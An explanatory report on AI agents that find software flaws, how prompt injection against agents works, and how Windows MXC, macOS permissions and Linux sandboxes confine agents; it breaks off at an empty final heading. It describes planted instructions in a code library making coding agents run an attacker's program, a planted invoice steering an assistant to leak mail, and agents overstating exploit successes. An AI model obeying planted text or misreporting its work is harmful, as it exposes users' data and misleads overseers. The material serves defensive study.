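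In 2026, AI models became able to find flaws in operating systems and other large programs faster than people can repair them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a mid-October run in which AI agents searched the latest Linux kernel. One group of agents selected the 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws in it within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these in isolated virtual machines and developed 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. The exploits came from 948 distinct flaws, at a cost of about $1,280 each. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for one exploit of this kind.

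OpenAI was testing its own model, but the maintainers' response provides some outside confirmation. Ten days after the run began, they had patched 61 of the flaws and were preparing patches for 43 more. The agents' reports were less reliable. In an early run, they claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned.

The result weakens the protection gained by giving an AI assistant a separate account, which keeps it away from the user's files only while the kernel enforces the boundary. OpenAI's researchers advise treating a well-resourced attacker's access to a limited account on an unpatched system as equivalent to full control.

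*Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on a larger search, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first weeks. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as serious.

Repairs came much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures showing that by 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects and 97 of them, about 6%, were known to be patched. Much of the usual 90-day repair period remained, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and they were also dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. The security company VulnCheck later found that Anthropic had reported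 less than 10% of its findings to maintainers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises Anthropic for withholding the details others need to judge the data.

Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued 1,093 fixes in November 2026, up from around 100 a month a year earlier, and credits AI with much of the increase. Attacks have grown more slowly so far. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that publicly listed flaws rose from about 45,000 in all of 2025 to more than 84,000 so far in 2026, while those that the US agency CISA confirmed attackers had used rose from 245 to 283. Evidence of attacks often appears months later, so the count of 283 may grow.

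Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200, of which 60 are still undiscovered. Similar AI tools probably find similar flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

AI can also search for flaws similar to known ones. OpenAI describes a system that extracts patterns from past vulnerability reports, looks for them in other programs and passes the strongest candidates to engineers. This method suits the software around an agent, where missing login checks and unsafe commands recur across products. It is less suited to the top path in the invoice table, which requires no coding error.

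### When the agent doing the inspection is attacked

An agent that inspects a stranger's code is reading untrusted text, often with permission to run programs. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They planted instructions in a code library and asked an agent to check the library for security problems, and the agent ran their program on the user's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code with three Anthropic models and on Codex with GPT-5.5.

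The demonstration shows that the attack can work on widely used products, but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that agents that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems should not read untrusted data. They consider human approval too weak a safeguard because people under time pressure stop reading the approval prompts. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most uses of AI to search outside code for flaws.

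A less drastic response is to run the inspecting agent in a disposable virtual machine with no passwords, private files or open network connection. OpenAI's agents reproduced the Linux flaws in similar isolated machines. Isolation limits the damage a misled agent can do, but the agent could still report that a malicious library is safe. A person or a conventional tool therefore has to confirm the findings, and a clean report on a stranger's code should be treated as weak evidence by itself.

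### Flaws likely to escape every method

Some harmful actions break no rule that a tester could check. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes how untrusted data can distort an agent's judgement without giving it a command. For example, a user asks an assistant to total her invoices, and one of them is a convincing invoice for goods she never ordered. It contains no planted instruction, and every permission and data flow is correct when the assistant adds it to the total, so someone has to know what she ordered to detect the fraud.

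Other flaws appear only after testing. The user may install a new tool, the developer may replace the model, or a sentence stored in memory may cause harm only when a later task uses it. Repeating the tests after each change helps, but no maker can test every combination of apps, tools and remembered text that its users will create.

Testing also misses very rare failures. An error that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will probably not appear in 3,000 trials, but an assistant that performs a million tasks a day would make it about ten times a day. Testers are also unlikely to find an entry point that nobody has thought of. Text in the hidden corners of a phone screen was one such entry point until researchers looked there. A maker can prepare for these flaws only by limiting what an agent can do after it has been misled.

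## How can the operating system confine an agent?

An operating system can confine an agent by giving its process less access than the user has and enforcing that limit whatever the model does. The forms of isolation differ mainly in how much of the user's environment the agent still shares. Windows is a good example to examine in detail because Microsoft has brought several of these forms under one set of rules since October 2025 and has published much of the code.

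### From a restricted process to a separate computer

A restricted process runs on the user's desktop like any other program, but the kernel blocks its access to most files and connections. A separate account with its own desktop session works as if a second person had logged in to the same computer. A container packages an application with everything it needs to run (Windows Latest, *WSL 3 does not exist, but WSL Containers are coming very soon*, 2026). The container has its own file system and processes but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor divides the hardware between it and the host. The strongest form of confinement is a separate computer, often one that a company rents in the cloud.

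In this table, a compromised agent is one whose model follows planted text or whose process runs an attacker's code.

| Form | Shared with the user's environment | What a compromised agent can still reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel and desktop session | Files, addresses and screen functions that its policy allows | Very little speed, but a task fails if the policy omits something it needs |
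| Separate account and session | Kernel, apps installed for everyone, folders open to everyone | Those apps and folders, any folder the user shares, any account signed in there | Memory for a second session, and the user has to share files with it |
| Container | Kernel, and any folder the developer connects | Connected folders and permitted addresses | Starts faster than a virtual machine, but the software must run in the packaged environment |
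| Small virtual machine | Hardware, through the hypervisor | Files the developer passes in and permitted addresses | Some start-up time and memory, and often copying files in and out |
| Separate computer | Network services and online accounts | Everything on that computer and every account signed in there | Rent or a second machine, and moving files to it |

The order is approximate. A separate session keeps the agent away from the user's screen, clipboard and keyboard, while a restricted process does so only if its policy blocks them. A separate session also makes it harder for a hostile program on the user's desktop to show the agent a false screen. But a separate account can give the agent access to more files. In the first Windows version, an agent's account could open any folder that every signed-in user could open, whereas a restricted process on Windows starts with almost no access.

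Moving an agent from a container to a virtual machine gives the biggest gain in isolation. Restricted processes, separate accounts and ordinary containers all rely on the same kernel as the user's programs, so one flaw of the kind OpenAI's agents found in Linux can defeat any of them. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the user's files. Microsoft is adding small virtual machines to its plans because language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, according to its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026).

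These machines now start quickly and use little memory. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on Microsoft's system, quotes Microsoft's own documentation as claiming about 100 milliseconds from launch to running code and about 100 MB of memory. At that rate, an agent that started a fresh machine for each of 200 commands would spend about 20 seconds starting them, and ten machines running at once would need about 1 GB. The fast start depends on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows, so on Linux the machine boots from scratch each time.

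Running an agent on a separate computer protects the user's laptop best, but it doesn't protect her online accounts. Microsoft rents companies cloud PCs for their agents through Windows 365 for Agents, and says that a compromise affects only a disposable cloud machine. Files on the laptop do stay protected, but if the invoice assistant is signed in to the user's mailbox from the cloud PC, an attacker who steers it can still read and send her mail.

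### From agent accounts to execution containers

Microsoft set out four principles for agents on Windows in October 2025. Each agent should have its own account. It should start with few permissions, gain more only when the user grants them, and lose them when the user revokes them. Agents that integrate with Windows should be signed by a trusted source so that Microsoft can block harmful ones. Windows should also help agents process data only for clearly defined purposes. Only the separate account and limited permissions confine an agent directly. A signature shows who made an agent, but a correctly signed agent can still follow instructions planted in an invoice.

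The experimental agent workspace put the principles into practice. It is a separate Windows session in which an agent has its own account and desktop and can operate apps while the user keeps working. Microsoft describes it as more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox, a disposable copy of Windows. The feature was off by default and only an administrator could turn it on, but doing so enabled it for everyone who used the computer. It had minor faults. The computer would not sleep while Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, had an active conversation, and a user who tried to shut down could see a warning that someone else was still using the PC.

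In November 2025, Microsoft described a preview of a second control, a layer between agents and MCP servers that handles consent, keeps records and applies security policies. It covers the tools an agent calls through MCP, but does not by itself limit programs that the model writes and the agent then runs.

Coding agents constantly run short programs that don't need a second desktop. In June 2026, Microsoft released an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which lets developers write rules in one way for several forms of isolation. The documentation warned developers not to treat any of its profiles as a security boundary. That warning remained in August, when Microsoft also admitted that some of the policies its software generated were overly permissive.

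According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, the warning disappeared on 6 October 2026. Microsoft made MXC generally available the next day and issued a patch release on 17 October. According to the notes, none of the isolation mechanisms changed when the warning disappeared. General availability therefore means that developers can rely on a stable interface, but it is not new evidence that the isolation withstands attack.

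Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists four types of container at the October release.

| MXC container | Form of isolation | Suited to | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Restricted process | Code the model has just written | Windows 11, macOS and Linux |
| Session | Separate account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and operating apps | Windows 11 |
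| WSL | Linux container | Linux development tools | Windows 11 |
| MicroVM | Small virtual machine | The riskiest operations | Experimental |

WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs Linux programs on Windows inside a virtual machine. A Linux container there shares the virtual machine's kernel rather than the Windows kernel, so it is better separated from the user's files than an ordinary container would be. Programs run more slowly when they access Windows files, though IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports Microsoft's claim that a new method makes this access up to twice as fast. Not every PC can use all four types, because session containers need a later build of Windows 11 than process containers do, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*.

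### How Windows turns a declaration into limits

The developer of an agent writes a configuration file that lists what a program needs: the command to run, the folders it may read, those it may also change, and the network destinations it may reach. The file also covers the clipboard, the display and simulated input. The agent has no control over the file, so it cannot grant itself more access.

Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the site's files but may only read the live server's configuration. If the model concluded that changing the configuration was the quickest way to finish, Windows would block the change, even though nobody was attacking the agent and the idea was reasonable from a narrow point of view.

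Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, traced how this works in the source code of the June preview. For a process container, MXC creates a new security identity with almost no access of its own, and the process runs under that identity instead of the user's. MXC then gives the identity access to each folder in the declaration. On recent versions of Windows, it passes the whole list in one call. Otherwise, it adds an entry to each folder's permissions and removes the entry when the program ends.

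The firewall rules apply to the same identity, so they restrict only this program. MXC creates the process in a suspended state and attaches the remaining limits, such as those on the clipboard, before the program can execute any instructions. The program also doesn't inherit the settings of the one that launched it, which on developers' machines often include access keys.

In 1970s terms, the process has become a principal with its own short list of permissions, and it no longer automatically gets all of the user's permissions (ambient authority). Inside a process container, the kernel applies the same limits to the shell as to every other tool, which closes the bypass Li and colleagues found in coding agents.

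A container confines only the parts of an agent that run inside it. A developer can put the code a model writes, individual tools or the entire agent in a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup where the agent stays in the user's session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. The agent's runtime then keeps the user's ordinary access, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in the runtime gets that access too.

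MXC protects only agents whose makers have built in support for it, and a user can't switch it on for other agents. GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw supported it in October 2026, and Microsoft listed Claude Code among the products that would follow.

### Enforcement, learning and permissive modes

A policy that leaves out one necessary file can stop a whole task, and a developer who has to guess which permissions are needed will tend to allow too much. MXC offers three modes to help with this. In enforcement mode, Windows blocks everything the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same actions and records each attempt. Permissive mode allows the actions and records them, although other Windows protections still apply. Clubic reports that the records are available only for process containers on Windows.

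Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant forgot that it needs a table of exchange rates and, later in the task, a template. In learning mode, the assistant may stop when it can't open the table, so the developer won't find out about the template until a second run. Permissive mode reveals both needs in one run. But if the test files include a planted invoice, permissive mode also lets the assistant follow the instructions in it, so this mode is suitable only for files the developer trusts.

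*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* describes another option, which monitors a trusted program and writes a policy based on what it accesses. The sandbox is off during that run, and Microsoft tells developers in its documentation never to use this option on untrusted code. Even after a clean run, the policy may allow more than the program needs because it is based on everything the program opened, so someone should still review it and remove unnecessary permissions.

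The features meant for companies were less complete. In October 2026, Microsoft had not yet delivered a way for administrators to use Intune, its device-management service, to impose rules on process containers independently of what a developer had declared. It was also still working on using Entra, its identity service, to tell an agent's activity from an employee's, and on using Agent 365 to monitor agents on PCs and intervene against individual ones. These features would let a security team cut off a compromised agent while the employee kept working.

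Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also reported on 8 October that Microsoft had left the identity controls and Intune policies for later. Microsoft had described the identity part, Entra support for agents, as "coming soon" a year earlier. Controls for Linux containers were further along. Administrators could already use Intune to limit where employees' container software comes from, and Microsoft Defender could record activity inside the containers.

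### Isolation on macOS and Linux

On other systems, MXC relies on existing tools. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, the mechanism behind Apple's app sandbox, which controls file access well but cannot filter connections by destination. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, MXC on a Mac rejects rules that allow or block specific sites, and Microsoft suggests sending traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each connection. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox, which builds on the same macOS features, supports lists of permitted sites. Microsoft could therefore close this gap without waiting for Apple.

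On Linux, MXC uses Bubblewrap by default, which needs no administrator rights and gives a process its own view of the file system and of other processes. Agent makers have also chosen different existing tools. Holmwood notes that Codex CLI used the restrictions built into macOS and Linux, while Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran its agent in a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer.

InfoQ (2026) describes Guardian Shell, a Linux project that uses the kernel to enforce a separate policy for each agent and requires no change to the agent's code. That is an advantage over MXC, which each agent's maker has to adopt. InfoQ concluded in June that no single confinement model dominated. The same assistant may therefore run under quite different limits on a work PC and on a Mac at home.

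### A policy for the invoice task

The following policy would suit the invoice assistant on Windows. It assumes that the whole assistant runs in a process container, reaches mail and messages through declared interfaces, and uses a model that runs on the laptop. If the model ran in the cloud, the policy would have to permit one more destination, and the assistant would send nearly everything it read there.

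| Rule in plain language | What it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read your own program files, but don't change them | Altering the assistant so that an attack outlasts the task | Ordinary use of the program |
| Read and change the spreadsheet of invoice totals, and open no other document | Reading her tax return, deleting her photos | Wrong totals in that spreadsheet |
| Connect only to the mail service and the messaging service | Uploading files to a stranger's website | Any use of her mail and messages |
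| Don't use the clipboard, look at other windows or simulate input | Reading a password she has just copied, clicking in her banking app | Nothing by these routes |

If the planted invoice directs the assistant to her tax folder, the kernel denies access. An upload to an unknown website fails too. But the assistant can still collect other messages from the mailbox and email them to the stranger. Windows can't distinguish this from fetching an invoice, because in both cases a permitted program connects to a permitted service. The recipient's address is inside the encrypted connection, where the firewall can't read it.

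Blocking the mail service would stop the leak, but it would also stop the task. A container can't restrict mail to one recipient, because it doesn't parse messages.

A developer can still limit what an attacker could steal. The mail program, running outside the container, could save this month's invoices to a folder. The assistant would then need that folder, the spreadsheet and the messaging service, but not the mailbox. The original policy allows six paths, from three private sources (the mailbox, the message history and the spreadsheet) to two channels out. The revised policy allows three, because the folder replaces the mailbox as a source and only one channel out remains. The folder also holds only one month's invoices, whereas the mailbox, the largest source, holds years of correspondence. However, someone has to set up the rule that picks out invoices, and the assistant can't search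 the mailbox for any that the rule missed.

Microsoft's small virtual machines would do little to stop this leak, since the assistant must still be able to reach the messaging service from inside them. They would help more if code hidden in an invoice ran through a flaw in the program that displays it. But Holmwood found that, in the preview, MXC copied permitted files into the machine and copied changed ones back only after the program had ended normally. If the assistant timed out halfway, the user would lose the entries it had already made in her spreadsheet.

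### Limits of confinement

Programs outside the container may trust what an agent produces and act on it with the user's full access.

Isolation layers also have flaws, and there is little published evidence of MXC's strength. Holmwood read the code but did not test the isolation, and he found several weak points that Microsoft's own comments acknowledged. When a developer shares a folder with a session container, the agent can access everything in it, so sharing a whole drive would undo the separation. Microsoft added a filter that drops such requests, which its comments call an emergency measure until Windows can grant narrower access. The preview also reused the same full Windows virtual machine for successive programs, so changes made by a hostile program could affect a later one.

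Developers who discussed MXC on the forum Hacker News in October were divided, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. Some welcomed it because setting up each system's sandbox correctly is difficult. One had almost no confidence in the code, and another claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. Someone counted about 350,000 lines of Rust, and another developer replied that at least half were comments or tests. Even 175,000 lines would be about 20 times the size of the seL4 kernel, far too many to meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since much of MXC's code serves other systems or translates rules that a kernel then enforces. But a mistake in translation can still leave open a folder that the developer meant to close.

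The notes recommend treating MXC for now as a guardrail against accidents, not as a boundary against a determined attacker. That is sensible until outside researchers have tried to break MXC and published their results. MXC is still useful in many cases, because many harmful actions by agents are accidents and planted text that steers only the model doesn't include a sandbox exploit.

A policy can also be too broad to protect much, even if it is perfectly enforced. If the developer of the invoice assistant allows the whole Documents folder instead of one spreadsheet, the assistant can open the tax return again. Developers have a reason to make policies too broad, since users complain when a task fails but don't notice when an agent has access it never uses. In a company, an administrator who knows where the sensitive files are can narrow the policy. The developer of an assistant for home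 users doesn't know what each user keeps in which folder, and so has to either request access to a broad set of folders in advance or ask each user.

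## How should users grant an agent access to apps and files?

When an agent's maker can't decide in advance what the agent may access, the user usually decides, through a permission prompt or a settings page. Operating system makers designed both for apps that need the same few things every time, but an agent's needs change with each task. How broad each permission is and how long it lasts therefore determine much of what an attacker can reach by misleading the agent.

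### How a permission request works

Suppose the invoice assistant on a Mac tries to open a spreadsheet in the user's Documents folder. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) describes how a system process intercepts the attempt and passes it to TCC (Transparency, Consent, and Control), the part of macOS that applies the user's privacy decisions. TCC first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access, which covers nearly every file. If it doesn't, TCC looks for an earlier decision about the folder. If there is none, macOS asks the user.

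macOS treats picking a file in an Open window as permission, so a user can also give an app access without seeing a prompt. This works well for a word processor, because the user would pick the document anyway. But people use agents partly to avoid finding files themselves, so agents depend much more on prompts and standing permissions.

Controlling other apps needs a separate permission. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, this helps ensure that accessibility and automation features don't bypass other protections. An agent that can operate the Mail app, for example, can read messages on the screen without opening the files that contain them.

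### Scope, duration, timing and inheritance

Permissions can be too coarse even when the user sets them separately for each agent. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 will ask for consent* (2025) points out that the Windows preview has one setting for six folders, so a user can't grant access to just one. To let an agent open a spreadsheet in Documents, the user must also give it access to Pictures. Separate permissions for each folder would be an improvement, but the agent could still open a tax return stored in the same folder as the spreadsheet.

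A one-time permission limits what an attacker can do later. If text planted by an attacker stays in the assistant's memory and takes effect a month later, the assistant will have to ask the user for access again. A standing permission saves the user that interruption, but it also lets the attacker use the access without a new request.

When to ask for permission is harder to settle. Before the task, the user can review all the permissions together and notice a risky combination, but the agent may not yet know what it needs. A prompt at the moment of use is more specific, but the task may have to wait if she is away from the computer. And if a planted invoice sends the agent to her tax folder, a prompt naming that folder may look like part of the job. A sensible compromise is for the user to approve foreseeable access at the start, and for the system to prompt her later only for additions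 and for actions she can't undo.

Some programs also receive access through the program that started them. macOS traces a command-line tool back to the app responsible for it and applies that app's permissions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) gives the example of an indexing tool that has no window to ask for consent in. If an app starts the tool, that app has to obtain the permission, and if the user runs it from Terminal, Terminal has to. Many people therefore give Terminal Full Disk Access, which extends to every tool they run from it. The alternative is to give each helper program only the access its parent passes on, but then the agent's maker has to decide what each helper gets.

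### From backup software to agents

Full Disk Access began as an exception for programs such as backup tools, which have to copy everything, including other apps' data, and so have little use for folder permissions. An app can't obtain this access through its own code. Shivam (2026) explains in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that the user has to grant it in System Settings.

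Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that the desktop versions of OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access, because it lets the agents do more kinds of tasks. Some people run agents on a separate Mac to avoid exposing their main one.

Many other apps used the exception beyond its intended purpose before agents did. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* that only a handful of the apps with this access on his own Mac were backup programs. The others included launchers, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and a football game.

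In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026), the Mac developer Michael Tsai writes that all but one of his own apps use Full Disk Access, often to work around a missing or broken interface in macOS. His spam filter needs the user's mail but not her messages or browsing history, and macOS has no permission for mail alone. Each app also has to provide its own instructions for granting access, so users see mostly text from the app, which might be dishonest, and little from Apple. Many apps need complete access even though they don't seem to, which makes it easier for a dishonest app to trick users into granting it. Users also can't check afterwards what an app opened.

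iPhone habits may add to the confusion. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, points out that someone who accepts every request from an iPhone app still can't expose her email or her encrypted messages to it, because iOS has no such permission. He thinks many Mac users wrongly expect the same protection and click OK to everything.

### The dispute over Muse

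In September 2026, the columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had read his messages without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he was testing it on an iPhone and a spare Mac mini when it suggested an article on a subject he had just discussed privately with a podcast co-host. Muse explained that its Mac app could read incoming notifications. Aten then found that Muse was copying his Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he had never given it Full Disk Access.

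Meta replied that this was impossible. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, the company says a user has to turn on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. Meta executive David Singleton also said that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

Independent checks support Meta's central claim. For *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) added test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs without a sandbox. macOS blocked the app from reading the Messages database. When he tried going through Terminal instead, a prompt appeared that Aten would probably have noticed. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded Muse's first run and showed that the app could open the right settings page but the user had to grant access there.

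Aten most likely granted the access without remembering or understanding it, as Tsai also believes. But Reece's test can't exclude an unknown flaw in macOS, and no published record shows what happened on Aten's Mac. An experienced technology columnist and the agent's maker could therefore disagree about a basic fact with no reliable way to settle it, and the agent's own account added to the confusion.

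### What Apple changed

Apple announced on 2 October 2026 that it would allow Full Disk Access only after "very explicit user action", and said the risks would grow as agents became more capable. It didn't mention Muse. In November it added the new controls to the second test version of macOS 27.3. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* and IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* describe the main differences.

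| | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3, second beta |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling other apps | One setting, Device Control and Data Access, also covers email, contacts, photos, the keyboard and the screen | Two settings: Accessibility for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override for automation |
| Choice of apps | All apps together | The user can allow Mail, for example, but not Messages |
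| Full Disk Access | The whole disk | Still available, but the approval screen lists the risks and encourages users to choose specific folders |
| Duration | Indefinite | Indefinite, or the app has to ask each time |
| Sign of use | None | A menu bar indicator while one app controls another through the override |

In its new warning for Full Disk Access, Apple tells the user that her Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. She then has to review and accept a list of what the app could do, including reading, changing, deleting and exporting all her data.

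The limits by app and folder are more useful than the warning. Tsai objected in October that a stronger warning only discourages people, because someone who installs an agent probably wants it to read some protected data. With the new controls, the user in the invoice task could give her assistant access to Mail and the folder with the spreadsheet, but not to her other folders. But she couldn't limit the assistant to this month's invoices or to one recipient, so the planted invoice could still make it leak data through Mail.

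Narrower access also helps only if agents can work with it. Apple told developers to make sure their apps can handle having access to only some folders or apps. An agent that stops until it gets access to the whole disk would push users back to granting the broad permission.

Apps that already have broad access keep it so that they don't break. The change was prompted by people who had already given an agent access to everything, but it doesn't protect them unless they review their settings. Makers of backup and assistive software can apply for entitlements that preserve the old behaviour for new installations, and well-known apps keep that behaviour for now without an entitlement.

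IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* reports an earlier discovery in the first beta's code that suggests Apple had considered other measures. When an app tries to read a protected file and fails, macOS can add it to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off, so the user only has to turn it on. A researcher found an inactive option to stop this and an unfinished feature called Private Folders. Neither is evidence of what Apple will release.

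macOS 27.3 was still in testing on 1 December 2026, when MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported a new public test version. IBTimes Australia had said that Apple was expected to release the finished version in December.

### Stronger protection for app data, and a way around it

macOS 27, released earlier in 2026, had already removed one prompt. An app that tried to read the protected data of another developer's app used to trigger a request for the user's approval. Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, quotes Apple's release note, under which macOS now refuses such access unless the user changes a setting. An agent can no longer get the data through one careless click. The drawback is that an app may report missing data when the real cause is a refusal the user never saw. Crosley expects this to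 affect tools that import or back up data from other apps.

macOS 27 also moved the database that holds a user's privacy decisions. In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai quotes a researcher who says that an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer rewrite those decisions. The same researcher found that Apple had extended protection to the data of some apps that run without a sandbox, using a list chosen by Apple. Firefox was on the list, but a password manager called MacPass was not. One reader complained that he could no longer edit Firefox files meant for users to change, and saw no way to opt out.

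All these controls assume that macOS enforces the user's decision correctly, but a flaw in earlier versions let attackers get around that decision. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* explains that Archive Utility, the Mac's built-in compression program, could reach almost any file the user could. This made it another confused deputy, which an attacker could use to copy data from Messages, Notes, Safari and WhatsApp without any special permission. The attack could also copy files from the Desktop and Documents folders after the user had clicked "Don't Allow".

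The attack required the user to run the attacker's program and to drag one file, but Mysk showed that both steps could be made to look like an ordinary installation. Dragging a file onto an app gives the app access to that file, just as choosing the file in an Open window does. When the app was Terminal, the access was permanent and extended to every program later run in Terminal. Users had no supported way to revoke it.

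Mysk reported the flaw on 17 October 2025, and Apple fixed it in macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. Archive Utility can no longer open protected areas, at least when another program starts it. The flaw doesn't explain Aten's case, since his report came six months after the fix and nothing suggests that Muse used such a method. But it shows that a program can get around a user's refusal if it can influence another program that has more access.

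### Rules for agents on phones

Phones give agents narrower access to apps, though Android is more open than iOS. According to Google's documentation, Android apps can use a declared interface called AppFunctions to offer operations such as creating a note. An assistant needs a special permission to call them.

Many apps won't declare every operation, so Google is also giving its assistant, Gemini, a way to operate apps through the screen. Google's *The Intelligent OS* (2026) describes an early version for selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps. The user can watch the task and take over at any point, and receives an alert before Gemini completes a sensitive action such as a purchase. The alert is most useful if ordinary software triggers it rather than the model, because planted text could cause the model to misclassify a purchase as not sensitive.

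Other developers' agents can't automatically use this route. They can ask the user to turn on an accessibility service, which can read the screen and act in other apps. On Android, the user must do this in the phone's settings, but the permission then covers far more than one task.

Apple has developers declare the actions Siri can perform in their apps. According to its App Intents documentation, developers can also have the system ask for confirmation before an action runs and specify whether the action may run while the phone is locked. The app's developer, who knows which actions are risky, therefore has a say in when the user has to confirm. MacRumors reports that in the iOS 27.3 test versions, Siri can do more across Apple's own apps and developers can create actions for it.

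Agents from other companies can do much less on an iPhone. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) noted in May, before iOS 27, that the ChatGPT feature built into iOS couldn't read a user's email. Apple also restricts what apps do with data they already have. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* reports that App Store rules require developers to get explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Apple relies on review and honest disclosure by developers to enforce this rule, because iOS can't follow the data once it reaches the developer's server.

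In the same invoice task, another company's assistant therefore couldn't read the mailbox at all on an iPhone. On Android, it could read the mailbox through an accessibility service, but the user would have to let it read whatever else appeared on the screen too.

### How much consent can achieve

The best-known study of phone permissions gives little reason to rely on warnings. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation, and only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean. A notable minority did understand the warnings, and the researchers noted that these users can warn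 others in reviews.

Android has since moved many requests to the moment of use, so those percentages don't describe today's phones. But a warning still has to interrupt someone who is trying to do something else. Apple ran into this problem in 2024, when macOS Sequoia began requiring users to confirm every month that an app could still record the screen. In *Banish Sequoia's Incessant Screen Recording Prompts* (2024), Mikah Sargent demonstrated an app that suppresses the prompts. Several early testers of the indicator in macOS 27.3 have made similar complaints, writing that it appears whenever an app uses system-level control, including window managers they approved long ago, and that they can't dismiss it.

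Coding agents provide newer evidence because they ask for approval so often. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) states that users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But it does mean that a harmful request arrives among many harmless ones. If an agent made 200 requests a month and one in 1,000 were harmful, the user would see a harmful one about every five months, after approving nearly 1,000 others.

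People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. That approach works for mistakes they can reverse, but interrupting the agent doesn't help once it has sent a private file.

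Asking users for permission less often may therefore protect them better than asking more forcefully. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reports that a sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84% in its internal use, because the agent could act freely within limits that the operating system enforced. These three results come from a company describing its own product, and none measures how many harmful requests users catch. An independent experiment could mix a few harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many people refuse the harmful ones.

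For the invoice assistant, the evidence favours asking the user only a few specific questions. Before the assistant first messages a new address, a prompt can show her the recipient, the text and the attached file so that she can check them. This is more useful than a monthly reminder that the assistant can read her mail, which she already knows. The assistant must also be unable to answer the prompt with a simulated click.

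### May an app refuse access that its user has approved?

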